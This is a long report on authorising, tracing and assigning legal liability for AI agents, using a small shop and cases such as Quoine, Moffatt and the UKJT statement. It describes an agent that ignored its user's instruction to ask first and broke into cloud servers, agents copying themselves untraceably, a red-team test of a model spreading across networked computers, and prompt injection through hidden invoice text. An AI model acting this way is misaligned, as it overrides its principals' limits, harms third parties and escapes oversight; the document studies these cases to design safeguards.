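| Period | 30 days from 9 a.m. on 4 January 2027 | The login expires |
| Stopping early | She or a named deputy disables the login, then the card | Both steps, which she tries out on the first day |
| Log | Every act, its time, the login, the instructions then in force, and who approved it | Hourly copies to storage that the AI agent can't change |

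These limits would have changed each of the leaks imagined earlier. If the owner tells the AI agent to send a supplier "everything we have", it has no card details to send, and the attachment needs her approval. If the agent tries to attach the customer file while sorting out a late delivery, it can't export it. Hidden text in a fake invoice may still hijack the model, but the model can't reach the card details, and its reply to the thief's address also needs her approval.

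Some risk remains, because the AI agent can still type customers' first names and purchases into an ordinary reply, and a thief may have taken over a real supplier's mailbox. The record also doesn't prevent the owner from making a bad decision herself, such as approving the thief's request. If she does, an investigator can see that she approved it, what her instructions were that day, and whether the AI agent followed them.

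### Tying the AI agent to its principal

The shop's record is useful only to people who can see it and believe that the owner wrote it. A supplier who receives an order at 3 a.m. needs to know straight away whether it came from an AI agent, whose agent it is, and whether the agent is allowed to place the order. South and colleagues propose answering these questions with three digital documents, or tokens. The tokens build on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the systems that already let people connect a calendar app to an airline account or use one account to log in to many websites.

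- The user ID token identifies the owner. An identity service issues it after she logs in, as it would for an ordinary website.
- The agent ID token identifies the AI agent and can describe its capabilities and limitations.
- The delegation token authorises this AI agent to act for this owner. She signs it digitally, and it can set out the limits, when they expire and where to check whether she has withdrawn them.

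The delegation token contains references to the other two, for example a hash of each. A hash is a short code computed from a document's contents, which changes if anyone alters the document. If an attacker swaps in a different owner or AI agent, the hashes no longer match. The supplier checks the signature and the hashes, confirms that the token is still valid, and compares the order with the limits.

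Sharing an agent's limits with the other side can also prevent honest mistakes. In one of South and colleagues' examples, a doctor's AI agent logs in to a patient portal with basic credentials. The portal treats the agent as able to do whatever a doctor can and gives it every record, including a video assessment. The agent can only process text, so it bases its diagnosis on the written notes and adds a standard caveat, which the doctor overlooks. If the credentials had included this limit, the portal could have asked for a person to review the video.

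A valid token shows that the owner delegated a task, but not that she wanted a particular act. If an AI agent obeys instructions hidden in an invoice, it still presents the same token and passes every check. The token also identifies the owner only as reliably as the login behind it. South and colleagues would allow that login to be anything from an email account to a more robust digital identity, and anyone can open an email account under a false name.

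Registries would tie AI agents to people more firmly by identifying the person or company first. *Law at the Speed of AI* set out an elaborate example in November 2026, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA). The principal, a person or company, registers the AI agent. The public entry omits the principal's name, which the registrar holds and discloses when the law provides for it. The principal then writes the agent's limits in a form that both lawyers and software can read. Before each significant act, a checking program outside the model compares the act with those limits. It allows the act, refuses it, asks the responsible person, or refers the question to a central system if it lacks the information to decide. A company on the other side of the transaction can check that the AI agent is registered and that its authority covers the act and hasn't been revoked.

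Ordinary login systems can confirm that a program has permission to open a file, but not whether the person who gave that permission had the right to give it, or who is legally responsible for the result. AULA is meant to cover both questions. The argument that this gap exists is persuasive, but there is little evidence so far that AULA would fill it, because its designers have left measuring its effect to future simulations. They also have a commercial interest in it. A company called Nooriam developed and maintains the protocols, and the paper invites governments and organisations to hold confidential commercial discussions.

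*Law at the Speed of AI* describes a less ambitious registry, proposed by the legal scholar Kevin Werbach, with three tiers. The basic tier gives an AI agent a unique identifier. The standard tier also records its function, its data permissions and who is responsible for it, and offers legal protections to encourage registration. The full tier adds a bond. The European Union's AI Act already requires providers to register systems it lists as high-risk, but the entry covers the system and its provider rather than what the system does each day, and most AI agents are probably not on the list.

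The shop probably doesn't need any of these registries, since its customers already know whose shop it is. The registries would be more useful when AI agents belonging to strangers deal with one another and neither side recognises the other's name or address.

### Where the tie breaks

The story of the man whose home internet connection brought the FBI to his door also shows how attempts to trace responsibility can fail. In the full version, Arbel and colleagues have his AI agent make seventeen copies of itself, which work with another company's model and a cluster of small open-source ones. Three months later, the small models no longer exist. A network-mapping service involved in the job says its AI systems only relay users' data, and nobody claims the AI agent that authorised one of the routes. The FBI can find the man because the network was his, but it can't tell which AI agent made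 the decision or whose mistake it was.

Under AULA, an AI agent can start another AI agent, called a sub-agent, but can't give it more authority than it has itself. If the shop's AI agent may spend $300 on an order, it could start a sub-agent with a limit of $100 but not one with a limit of $500. The sub-agent gets its own entry under its parent's, so its acts can be traced to the owner even after it has shut down. The common law is stricter with human agents, who generally can't delegate their authority without the principal's consent. *Law at the Speed of AI* points out that this rule doesn't govern AI agents, because they aren't agents in the legal sense. The purpose of the rule still applies to them, since the principal chose whose judgment to rely on.

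IMDA notes that existing login systems are typically built for one person per login, with a fixed set of permissions. They don't work well when AI agents start sub-agents, or when one AI agent works for several people who have different permissions.

AI agents can also make copies of themselves that are never recorded. *Law at the Speed of AI* reports a test by Anthropic's Frontier Red Team of whether an openly available model could spread through a network of eight computers. The testers made the computers trivially easy to break into, and the model reached all eight in four of five trials. AULA couldn't stop an AI agent from copying itself like this, but the unauthorised copy would have no valid registration, so a bank that deals only with registered AI agents would turn it away. That protection depends on how many banks, shops and computing companies adopt the same rule.

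In a small business, a shared password is the most likely reason that an action can't be traced to whoever took it. If an AI agent uses the owner's login to send a customer file, the mail server's log will show that the owner sent it. If her assistant uses the same login, the log won't show which of the three sent the file. IMDA recommends that each AI agent have its own identity, tied to a person, a department or a supervising AI agent, and that the log show whether the agent was acting independently or for a particular user. A separate login costs a small business almost nothing and would probably help it more than any registry.

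Anonymous operators are harder to deal with, because credentials can't identify someone who never applied for them. A website can refuse orders from AI agents that lack credentials, but that won't stop an attacker, who can break in without the website's permission.

### How carefully people approve

Some of the shop's limits rely on the owner to review a request and decide whether to approve it. The best available figures on how well people do this come from Anthropic and cover programmers using Claude Code, the company's AI agent that writes and runs software.

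Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid professional testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment and approved or refused an AI agent's commands. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the evaluation was about. Only 143, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

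Anthropic ran its automated check on the same commands, and it blocked 937, or 89%. These included 800 that human testers had approved, while the testers blocked only six that the check had allowed. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, so adding a person to the automated check would have made almost no difference in this experiment.

The experiment may understate how careful people are at work, because the testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose. Each tester also faced only one kind of test, a single swapped command. Anthropic used the results to justify a change to its product, which now sends most commands to the automated check instead of the user. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, finds it easy to believe that constant requests wear people out. He notes that the automated check still missed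 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims.

Anthropic's figures from real use are consistent with this. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, though most of those requests are probably harmless, so the rate alone proves little. When the AI agent presents a plan for the whole job, users reject it 39% of the time. Their reasons may have nothing to do with danger, but they are at least reading the plans. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission requests switched off.

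Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful act that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those using the automated check. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own settings, so the people or projects in the two groups may have differed.

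People can supervise an AI agent by interrupting it as well as by approving its acts one by one. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) looked at how people's habits change as they gain experience with Claude Code. Users let it run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions when they were new and in over 40% by their 750th session. More experienced users also interrupted it more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% among users with about ten sessions. A turn is one stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.

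Anthropic thinks experienced users still supervise the AI agent, but do so by letting it work and stepping in when something needs correcting. The figures fit that interpretation, but interrupting the agent doesn't necessarily mean catching something dangerous. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical information or a correction, and another 17% of interruptions were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who stay for 750 sessions may also differ from those who leave after ten.

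The February study also sampled 998,481 actions by AI agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. The figure was 87% on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex, so people seem to supervise less closely when the agent's work is harder to follow. Anthropic used Claude to make these classifications, and the company couldn't see approvals in its customers' own systems.

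### Each act, some acts or afterwards

Suppose the shop's AI agent takes 40 actions a day, or 1,200 over the 30 days. Approving each one, at ten seconds apiece, would take the owner three hours and twenty minutes. Narrower access has already reduced the expected loss from a leak to $300. If she catches 13.6% of leaks, the same share of dangerous commands that the testers caught, her approvals save about $41. She could do more good by spending the time on almost any other part of the authorisation record.

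Suppose instead that she approves only the acts listed there, and that they come up twice a day. She can spend a minute on each of the 60 requests and finish in an hour. If she then caught half of the leaks, which is a guess, her approvals would save $150. In Anthropic's experiment, people caught only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session, so requests need to make the danger easy to see as well as being rarer.

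IMDA recommends that approval requests be short and state the risk, and that people give a written reason before approving or rejecting a high-risk act. In one of its case studies, Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy explains complicated commands in plain language, including their side effects. It can also ask for approval again if a command resembles one the user has already approved but does something riskier. For the shop, "Send a file containing 400 customers' addresses to someone you have never emailed before?" would be a better request than "Allow email tool? Yes or no".

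When the shop's owner chooses which acts need her approval, she has to consider how much damage each could do as well as whether it can be undone. Only 0.8% of actions in Anthropic's February study appeared irreversible. At that rate, she would see about ten requests a month if she had to approve every irreversible act. The shop's rate is probably higher, because nearly half of the actions in the study were in software engineering, where people can often undo a change. The shop's AI agent emails customers all day, and Anthropic gives emailing a customer as an example of an irreversible act.

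Before giving its internal IT requests to an AI agent, Dayos, a company in IMDA's case studies, scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether staff could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically review it.

| Requests | Share | What the AI agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| Minor and fully reversible, such as password resets | 60% | Acts without an engineer; the user who asked confirms the result, and a reviewer checks a sample every two weeks |
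| Moderately serious and partly reversible, such as repairing a failed connection | 30% | Finds the cause and proposes a fix; an engineer must approve it |
| Serious and hard to reverse, such as security changes | 10% | Nothing |

The last row is easy to overlook when designing approvals. If a mistake would be very damaging and approvers can't be relied on to catch it, the AI agent shouldn't have the power to make it. For the same reason, Willison would rather give AI agents no access to data and tools that could cause serious harm. He describes a malicious software package with routine-looking instructions to download some files and then run the tests. The download program steals the user's data. Someone approving the download command would see nothing unusual, and Willison doubts that an automated check could stop it either.

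Reviewing acts afterwards works well for Dayos's password resets, because staff can correct mistakes, but it comes too late to prevent a leak of customer records. A weekly look at the log is still worth the shop owner's time, since she could stop the AI agent from repeating a mistake and might find that it has access it never uses. An automated check can screen the routine acts that nobody has time to approve, but Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

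Approvals also need a rule for when nobody answers. IMDA suggests refusing the act by default if the human supervisor can't be reached. If software had enforced that rule, Alice's AI agent could not have used her being asleep as a reason to go ahead without her, and no unapproved change would have gone live on the head of engineering's day off.

### The moral crumple zone

If people approve 86% of clearly dangerous commands, it may be unfair to blame one of them for approving the command that caused a disaster. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish made a version of this argument in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. Elish argued that in a highly automated system, the nearest human can absorb the blame, which protects the reputation of the system and its designers.

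One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in confusing conditions. They made serious mistakes, but years of automated flying had given them little practice at this. Blaming only the pilots leaves out the people who designed this division of work between pilot and autopilot.

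*Law at the Speed of AI* describes a similar problem, in which the human in the loop stands between a system that the law may require people to use and an outcome for which the law holds that human responsible. Part of its solution is to record every approval against a named person, so that "reflexive approval is attributable". That helps establish who clicked, and AULA would also limit how many requests reach each person. But the paper accepts that it can't guarantee how well someone evaluates a request. A named approval could therefore make it easier to blame a person who had no real chance of spotting the danger.

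The obvious reply to Elish is that approvers are sometimes at fault. Suppose the owner's assistant receives two requests a day. Each one shows him the file, the recipient and a warning about customers' addresses, and he can refuse without annoying anybody. If he approves one without reading it, it seems fair to hold him responsible, because he had the time, the information and the power to stop it. Approvers who never faced blame would also have less reason to read the requests.

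Now suppose he receives 200 requests a day, each a line of computer code, and the owner complains whenever he slows things down. He clicks "yes" on the one that leaks the customer file. His click is a cause of the leak, but most of the blame should go to the owner because she made careful review impossible. A log with only his name and the time wouldn't show the difference between the two cases. It should also include what the screen showed him, how many requests he had already answered that day, and who designed the approval process.

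IMDA suggests measuring whether oversight still works by tracking how often people reject or change what the AI agent proposes and how quickly they respond. A low rejection rate may mean that reviewers are approving everything without looking, or that the agent rarely proposes anything bad. A company could find out which by occasionally inserting a harmless fake request that anyone paying attention would refuse, much as airports insert fake images of weapons into the X-rays their screeners watch. If most of the staff approve the fakes, the company should redesign the process instead of disciplining whoever happened to approve a real bad request.

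Under the Singapore framework, both the organisations that deploy AI agents and the people who oversee them remain accountable. Senior leaders decide what the agents may be used for and what data they may reach; product teams build, test and monitor them; security teams look for weaknesses; and users follow the rules and report problems. In the framework's example, the accounting firm PwC Singapore uses AI agents to draft parts of internal reports, and staff must review each draft before using it. The owner of the use case, a separate person, is accountable for ensuring appropriate human oversight. A reviewer who misses an error can therefore point to someone who was responsible for making the review workable.

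The shop owner set up the approvals and answers them herself, so she can't complain that somebody else gave her too many. But the provider designed the approval screen. If the provider hid the recipient's address behind three menus, her approval shouldn't count for much when they dispute how to divide the loss.

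## Tracing an agent's act to a person under existing law

A claimant who has lost money because of an AI agent has to find a person to sue and a legal rule that makes that person pay. The shop's record helps establish what the owner allowed, but which rule applies depends on what the agent did. If the agent placed an order, a court asks whether the owner made a contract. If it gave a customer false information, the court asks whether the owner is responsible for the statement. If it leaked a file or broke into a computer, the claimant will usually have to prove that somebody was careless.

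Courts have decided very few cases about who is liable for an AI agent's act, so lawyers mostly reason from older cases about simpler software. They can also draw on two non-binding opinions from 2026: the discussion paper from IMDA's working group in Singapore, and the UKJT's statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues.

### Contracts that no human saw

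Suppose a supplier's website mistakenly lists a $400 crate of candles at $4. The shop's AI agent orders 20 crates for $80, well within its spending limit, and the website's software accepts the order at once. The supplier notices the next morning and wants to cancel.

The closest authority is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), which binds lower courts in Singapore and may influence judges elsewhere. B2C2 used its own software to trade cryptocurrency on Quoine's exchange. The software based its prices on other traders' orders, so B2C2's director, Maxime Boonen, gave it a fallback price to keep it trading if there were none. The price was 10 Bitcoin for one unit of Ethereum, another cryptocurrency. In April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update one of its own programs, and it stopped generating new orders. B2C2's software offered Ethereum at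 the fallback price, and the exchange matched the offers with orders from two customers' accounts. In 13 trades, B2C2 received about 3,093 Bitcoin for Ethereum worth about 12 Bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

No human knew about the trades when they happened, but the software still made contracts. A court can undo a contract if one side was mistaken about a fundamental term, such as the price, and the other side knew. Two programs had made these trades, so the court had to decide whose knowledge counted. The judges disagreed about whether the mistake undid the contracts.

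Four of the five judges considered what the programmer, Boonen, had known and intended. B2C2's software was deterministic, so it always gave the same output for the same input, and its prices reflected his choices. The majority asked whether, when he set the fallback price, he knew or had reason to know that only a mistaken trader would ever accept it, and meant to profit from that. They found that he did not, because he had set the price to keep the software running. The trades stood, and Quoine had broken its contract with B2C2 by cancelling them.

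The fifth judge, Jonathan Mance, would have asked what a reasonable trader would think on learning of the trades. The answer was easy, since Boonen himself had emailed Quoine the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords", and that using them shouldn't entitle a trader to keep a windfall that any honest trader would expect to give back.

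The supplier probably has to deliver the candles under the majority's approach, because nobody set up the shop's AI agent to hunt for pricing errors. Under Mance's approach, the supplier can probably cancel, because any shopkeeper would see that $4 is a mistaken price for a $400 crate.

The majority's test is hard to apply to an AI agent built on a language model. IMDA's group pointed out that such an agent may make choices that no programmer or user contemplated. The developer never thought about candles, the provider wrote general instructions, and the owner asked only for stock. A court looking for a human who knew about the mistake would rarely find one, so almost every bargain would stand, even if the AI agent had written in its reasoning that the price was obviously wrong. Mance's test avoids this result, but the group objected that traders couldn't rely on a deal until a court had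 decided what was commercially reasonable. That uncertainty seems a minor drawback when the price is wrong by a factor of a hundred, but a more serious one when the candles are merely cheap.

The majority's test at least covers what people learn later, up to the moment of the contract. If the owner sees at nine o'clock that her AI agent is buying mispriced candles and leaves it running to profit from the error, she can't rely on her earlier ignorance to defend the orders it places at ten.

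By 2000, American legislators had answered the more basic question of whether software can make a contract at all. The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) is a model statute that has legal force only in states that adopt it, and nearly every state has. Under Minnesota's version, Minnesota Statutes' *Automated Transactions*, two "electronic agents" can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of" what they did. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, codified in the U.S. Code chapter *Electronic Records and Signatures in Commerce*, also protects contracts made through electronic agents, but only if the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound", and parties can dispute whether it is.

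Suppose the owner told the AI agent to buy only from three listed suppliers, and it buys from a fourth. The fourth supplier saw a valid card and the shop's name and couldn't have known about the list. A court would probably hold the owner to the order, because she gave the software the means to place it. The model statute's rule on errors wouldn't help her, because it doesn't cover mistakes by the buyer's own AI agent. It lets people undo certain mistakes they make themselves while dealing with somebody else's software, such as typing 100 instead of 10 on a page that never asks them to confirm.

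A person who authorises an AI agent could protect herself with a contractual right to cancel. The majority in *Quoine* stressed that the traders had chosen not to bargain for any right to review their trades. IMDA's group gives the example of a company whose AI agents buy goods all week, while a person reviews the purchases only at the end of the week. The company could negotiate a right to reverse any purchase within a week. A large buyer might get such a term from its suppliers, but a small shop probably wouldn't.

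### False statements to customers

An AI agent can also cause loss by telling somebody something untrue. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected Air Canada's attempt to blame its chatbot for such a loss. After a death in the family in 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot about reduced bereavement fares. It replied that customers could apply up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket. Its answer linked to another page on the airline's website, which ruled out applications after the trip. Moffatt paid $1,630.36 for two flights and applied within the 90 days, but got no refund.

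The tribunal, a small-claims body in British Columbia, treated this as negligent misrepresentation. The customer had to show that the airline owed them a duty of care and carelessly made an untrue or misleading statement, and that they reasonably relied on it and suffered a loss as a result. The tribunal called the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for itself "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was part of the website. It awarded $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 including interest and fees.

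The result seems right, but the decision is a weak precedent. It binds no court, and Air Canada, represented by an employee rather than a lawyer, gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked and no copy of the contract terms the airline relied on. The reasoning on carelessness is also thin. The tribunal asked why customers should have to check one part of a website against another, which explains why Moffatt was entitled to believe the chatbot but doesn't identify what the airline had done wrong in building or testing it.

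The UKJT would look harder for a human failing. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, it would focus on the careless decisions in design, testing and deployment that allowed the false answer, rather than on the answer itself. The UKJT thinks a business is likely to be responsible for a chatbot that it presents as communicating on its behalf, but that somebody who passes on text labelled as AI output, without vouching for it, probably isn't responsible for that text. The shop's AI agent answers from the shop's address in the shop's name, so the owner would have trouble disowning its answers. But a customer who bought a lamp after the agent wrongly described it as waterproof might still have to show that the owner had never tested the agent on product questions, or had given it no product information.

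If a shop's AI agent publicly accuses a rival of selling fakes, the rival would sue for defamation. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT) asks whether a person "participated in, or authorised" the publication. Reading a post before it goes out makes a person more likely to meet that test, but deliberately using AI to publish statements for a business also makes liability more likely. An owner who lets her AI agent run the shop's social media therefore gains little by not reading its posts.

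### Who was careless in Alice's case

When an AI agent harms a stranger, there may be no contract or false statement to sue on, and the claimant usually has to prove negligence. IMDA's group tested this on the case of Alice. While she slept, her AI agent broke into a cloud company's servers to get her a place in a class. The cloud company and the customers whose documents leaked want compensation. The terms of use set by the agent's provider forbid illegal activities, warn that the agent may take unexpected actions, and make users responsible for whatever it does.

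The claimants have to show that somebody owed them a duty of care. The group agreed that carelessness by the people behind the AI agent could foreseeably harm the claimants, but Singapore law also requires proximity, a close enough relationship between the two parties. The provider has never dealt with most of the people its AI agent could harm, and a duty to all of them would come close to a duty to the whole world. But the provider also wants people to use its product on a huge scale and already has to fix security flaws in it, which supports finding a duty. Some members also argued that whoever has more control over an AI agent ought to keep its potential victims in mind.

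Another obstacle in English law is that courts rarely let strangers recover purely financial losses in negligence. Victims of identity theft have usually lost money without suffering injury or property damage, and the shop's customers would face the same problem after a leak. They may have a better claim under data-protection law, which both the Singapore paper and the UKJT's statement leave out.

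If a duty exists, the next question is what each party should have done. The group began with what each party controlled.

| Party | What reasonable care might have involved | How the group saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training the model to follow instructions; blocking illegal or harmful acts; disclosing remaining weaknesses | Has most influence over the model's basic behaviour but limited knowledge of how people will use it |
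| Supplier of the browser tool | Possibly blocking websites known to be harmful | The tool worked as intended, so the answer may depend on how the AI agent carried out the hack |
| Provider | Testing for disobedience and illegal acts; building in approvals; warning users | Its disclaimer may limit its duty, but if every company relies on disclaimers, users end up with all the risk |
| Alice | Telling the AI agent to ask first; watching what it does | She gave the instruction, and watching constantly could be a large burden |
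| Cloud company | Ordinary security; possibly measures to keep AI agents out | It had met the industry standard; otherwise it might recover less and owe money to its own customers |
| Customers whose documents leaked | Choosing where to keep their documents | Claimants only |

This analysis is fairly favourable to Alice. The provider marketed the AI agent to the general public, so members proposed judging her as a "reasonable non-technical user", and such a user could do little more than tell the agent to ask before taking risky steps. A company with its own engineers might have to meet a higher standard.

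The AI agent's written reasoning also helps her. In it, the agent mentioned her instruction to ask first and then gave reasons for going ahead, which suggests that it would have ignored a better-worded instruction too. If so, a flaw in her wording made no difference. The group was cautious about this evidence because such reasoning can be unreliable.

A claimant who proves carelessness may still lose if the harm was too remote, and the group disagreed about whether anyone could have foreseen a break-in. The group accepted that everyone involved might have taken reasonable care, in which case negligence law would leave the cloud company and its customers to bear their own losses.

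The UKJT's view of harm from AI acting autonomously sounds more favourable to claimants, but Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes an exception where "acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". The usual test in negligence is whether the kind of harm was foreseeable. If a court considers the act instead, a break-in by a booking assistant may well fall within the exception, even though financial loss from a leak is much easier to foresee.

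In England, the developer is harder to hold liable than the provider. Whittaker reports the UKJT's view that in most circumstances the maker of a general-purpose model is unlikely to be liable for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses of it, but that the maker of a narrowly targeted application is likely to be liable.

A California law known as AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law doesn't create new liability, and defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability or argue that somebody else was at fault. In Alice's case, the provider couldn't defend itself by arguing that the AI agent decided on the break-in alone, but it could still argue that nobody could have foreseen the break-in.

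### Proving what caused the loss

Even if the shop's customers show that the owner was careless in not spending the $400 on testing and narrower access, they must also prove that this failure caused the leak. English courts normally ask whether the loss would have happened but for the defendant's breach, which is hard to answer when software can behave differently each time it runs.

Deka Chambers' *You could be liable for not using AI* (2026) quotes the UKJT's suggestion that experts could fill gaps in the evidence "through experimentation". An expert could give the same task to the same AI agent many times, with the precautions and without them. In the shop's case, 1,000 runs without the precautions would produce about ten leaks, and 1,000 runs with them would produce about three. The precautions would therefore prevent about seven leaks in ten, so there is roughly a 70% chance that the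 owner's failure to take them caused this leak. Civil courts generally require a probability of more than 50%.

If the precautions would have cut the number of leaks only from ten to six, the chance would be 40% and the customers would lose, even though her carelessness had made a leak considerably more likely. English law has an exception that might help them. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services*, workers had inhaled asbestos while working for several employers, and scientists couldn't establish whose asbestos had made them ill. The court held that it was enough for an employer's breach to have materially increased the risk. The UKJT suggests that the opacity of AI might lead courts to approach causation differently too. That is uncertain, because English judges have kept the exception narrow and been wary of deciding cases on statistics alone.

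A separate rule covers failings that combine to produce one loss. According to Mishcon de Reya, a claimant may succeed by showing that a defendant "materially contributed to the damage", even if no single breach was necessary or sufficient to cause it. Courts already use this rule for industrial disease and medical negligence, and the UKJT sees no reason in principle not to use it for AI. It could help a claimant when a model's poor training, a provider's weak filter and a principal's loose settings all contributed to the loss.

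The people IMDA consulted disagreed about how serious the problem of proof is. Some thought it was familiar and that courts would cope. Others thought AI agents were far harder to investigate than anything before them, because the fault may lie in training data that the claimant can't see, and nobody can define how much data is enough. The UKJT agrees with the first group. Experiments make that view plausible for a leak that happens once in a hundred tasks. They help much less when a break-in happens once in a million tasks, when the provider has retired the model, or when a customer has lost $300 and can't pay for an expert.

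A court may treat a claimant's evidence generously if the defendant's own breach made better evidence, such as records, unavailable. In *Moffatt*, the tribunal accepted the customer's figure for the bereavement fare because Air Canada was best placed to provide the actual fare and hadn't. IMDA's group also suggested requiring companies to keep records, presuming certain facts in the claimant's favour, and setting up a faster, simpler forum for consumer disputes about AI.

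### Why an AI agent isn't a legal agent

Most lawyers reject the idea that a principal must automatically answer for an AI agent, because the law of agency concerns relationships between persons. The idea may still appeal to someone who can't prove carelessness, and the name "agent" makes it seem plausible.

The standard American source is the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a private body, which judges often follow but don't have to. *Artificial Intelligence and Agents* (Seng and Tan, 2021) quotes the Restatement's rule that only a legal person can be an agent, which excludes objects and animals. In one of the Restatement's examples, a child who uses a computer to buy something for a parent may be the parent's agent, but the computer isn't.

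The legal scholars Samir Chopra and Laurence White argue for treating software as a legal agent anyway. A child can make a contract that binds a parent even if she cannot make one that binds herself, so perhaps an agent needs no rights of its own. Seng and Tan reply that the child must at least understand and consent to what she is doing. They also think treating software as an agent is unnecessary, because the law already holds people to what they do through tools. If a man trains his dog to fetch beer from a shop that lets him pay later, he owes the shop for the beer even when the dog goes without being told to. The official comments on the American model statute similarly treat an electronic agent as the tool of the person who uses it.

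Whether the law treats an AI agent as a legal agent or as a tool matters when the AI agent exceeds its authority. The principal of a human agent can escape a contract if the agent neither had permission to make it nor appeared to have it. The other party can then sue the human agent for claiming an authority she didn't have. If the shop's AI agent were a legal agent, the owner might escape in the same way, but the supplier couldn't sue the AI agent in her place, because it is software. Treating the AI agent as the owner's tool makes it harder for her to get out of the contract, which is a good reason to prefer that approach for contracts.

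Seng and Tan also relied on the claim that AI systems weren't truly autonomous because they couldn't handle a wide variety of new tasks. That claim has become much harder to defend since 2021, but the Restatement's rule doesn't depend on it.

Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, instead treat agency law as a list of problems for engineers to solve, such as how to limit an agent's authority and how to stop it from misbehaving. They look to ordinary software controls for many of the solutions. They find that computer science has no good equivalent of the human agent's duty of loyalty, and want developers to train models to avoid conflicts of interest. These measures could prevent some losses, but they don't help a court decide who pays for the rest.

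The tool approach leaves a gap for accidents. Suppose a careful shop owner hires an assistant who carelessly sends the customer file to a stranger. The shop is vicariously liable if the assistant is legally at fault. If an AI agent sends the file instead, the owner is not liable in negligence under the UKJT's analysis, provided she chose, limited and supervised the agent with reasonable care. She can therefore reduce her legal risk by replacing the assistant with an AI agent that leaks customer data just as often. Gabison and Xian's assumption that American principals are vicariously liable for AI agents would close this gap, but it is hard to reconcile with the Restatement.

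In some settings, English law holds people answerable through duties that they can't escape by delegating the work. Mishcon de Reya's examples are an employer's duty to provide a safe system of work and a hospital's duty to treat its patients safely. The UKJT thinks that a hospital is likely to be liable if AI causes harm of the kind it had to prevent, even if the hospital took proper care in deciding to use the AI. A shop probably owes its customers no such duty over their data.

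In *Mobley v. Workday*, an American hiring case, Derek Mobley alleged that Workday's screening software had discriminated against him when he applied for jobs with employers that used it. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let the case continue on the theory that Workday was those employers' agent, because they had delegated part of their hiring to it. The ruling is consistent with the Restatement because it treated the company, not its software, as the agent. The allegations had not yet been proved, but under the ruling's reasoning a provider that takes over its customers' decisions may become directly liable for them. In its working notes on the case, IMDA asks whether it matters that a provider acts as the customer's agent rather than just on the customer's instructions.

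### The argument over strict liability

IMDA's group considered strict liability because everyone in Alice's case might have been careful. Victims could claim against any of several companies, which would then divide the bill according to how much control each had, or the law could name one company to pay first. The group thought it would be hard to choose that company or to decide which others should share the bill.

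Supporters thought strict liability would spare victims a technical dispute they would struggle to win. They also expected it to encourage providers to build better safeguards and sell AI agents for narrower purposes. Some saw a parallel with the English reservoir case, since an AI agent's unexpected act is a little like water escaping from a reservoir.

Opponents replied that courts have applied that rule to dangerous things, and an AI agent that books classes isn't obviously dangerous. They argued that an AI agent's mistakes can spread more widely and unpredictably than water from a burst reservoir, and that companies may leave the market if they face unlimited claims. They also worried that users would become careless, and that companies that invest in testing would be treated no better than those that don't.

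The last objection is the weakest. A careful company pays under the same rule as a careless one, but pays less often. In the shop example, a filter that halves leaks also halves what the provider owes. Unlimited claims are a more serious worry, especially for small providers.

The group discussed several compromises, such as applying strict liability only to high-risk uses or only when a business sells to consumers. Others were a cap on compensation and a limit on how many steps away from the AI agent a victim can be. In Alice's case, the cloud company is one step away and its customers are two. A one-step limit would compensate the company but not the customers who suffered identity theft, although they could have done least to prevent it. A cap seems fairer because it would at least give each of them something.

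Lawmakers could also keep negligence but reverse part of the burden of proof, so that the provider has to show it tested the AI agent properly. That makes sense because the provider has the test results and the victim doesn't. It wouldn't help the victim if the provider had been careful.

### Getting the money back from the provider

Suppose the shop owner has paid her customers and believes that a faulty filter caused the leak. She would look first at her contract with the provider. Whittaker reports that the UKJT expects contracts to decide most disputes between companies in the supply chain. A contract can include a warranty that the filter works, or an indemnity under which the provider repays what she has to pay others. It can also cap the provider's liability, as standard terms often do.

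Some countries restrict such terms. Singapore has the Unfair Contract Terms Act and a separate law on fair trading with consumers, and English courts can strike out some unreasonable exclusions. A vague warning may not protect a provider much either. IMDA's group thought providers should describe an AI agent's limits in language users understand, and shouldn't exaggerate its reliability and then rely on a sweeping disclaimer.

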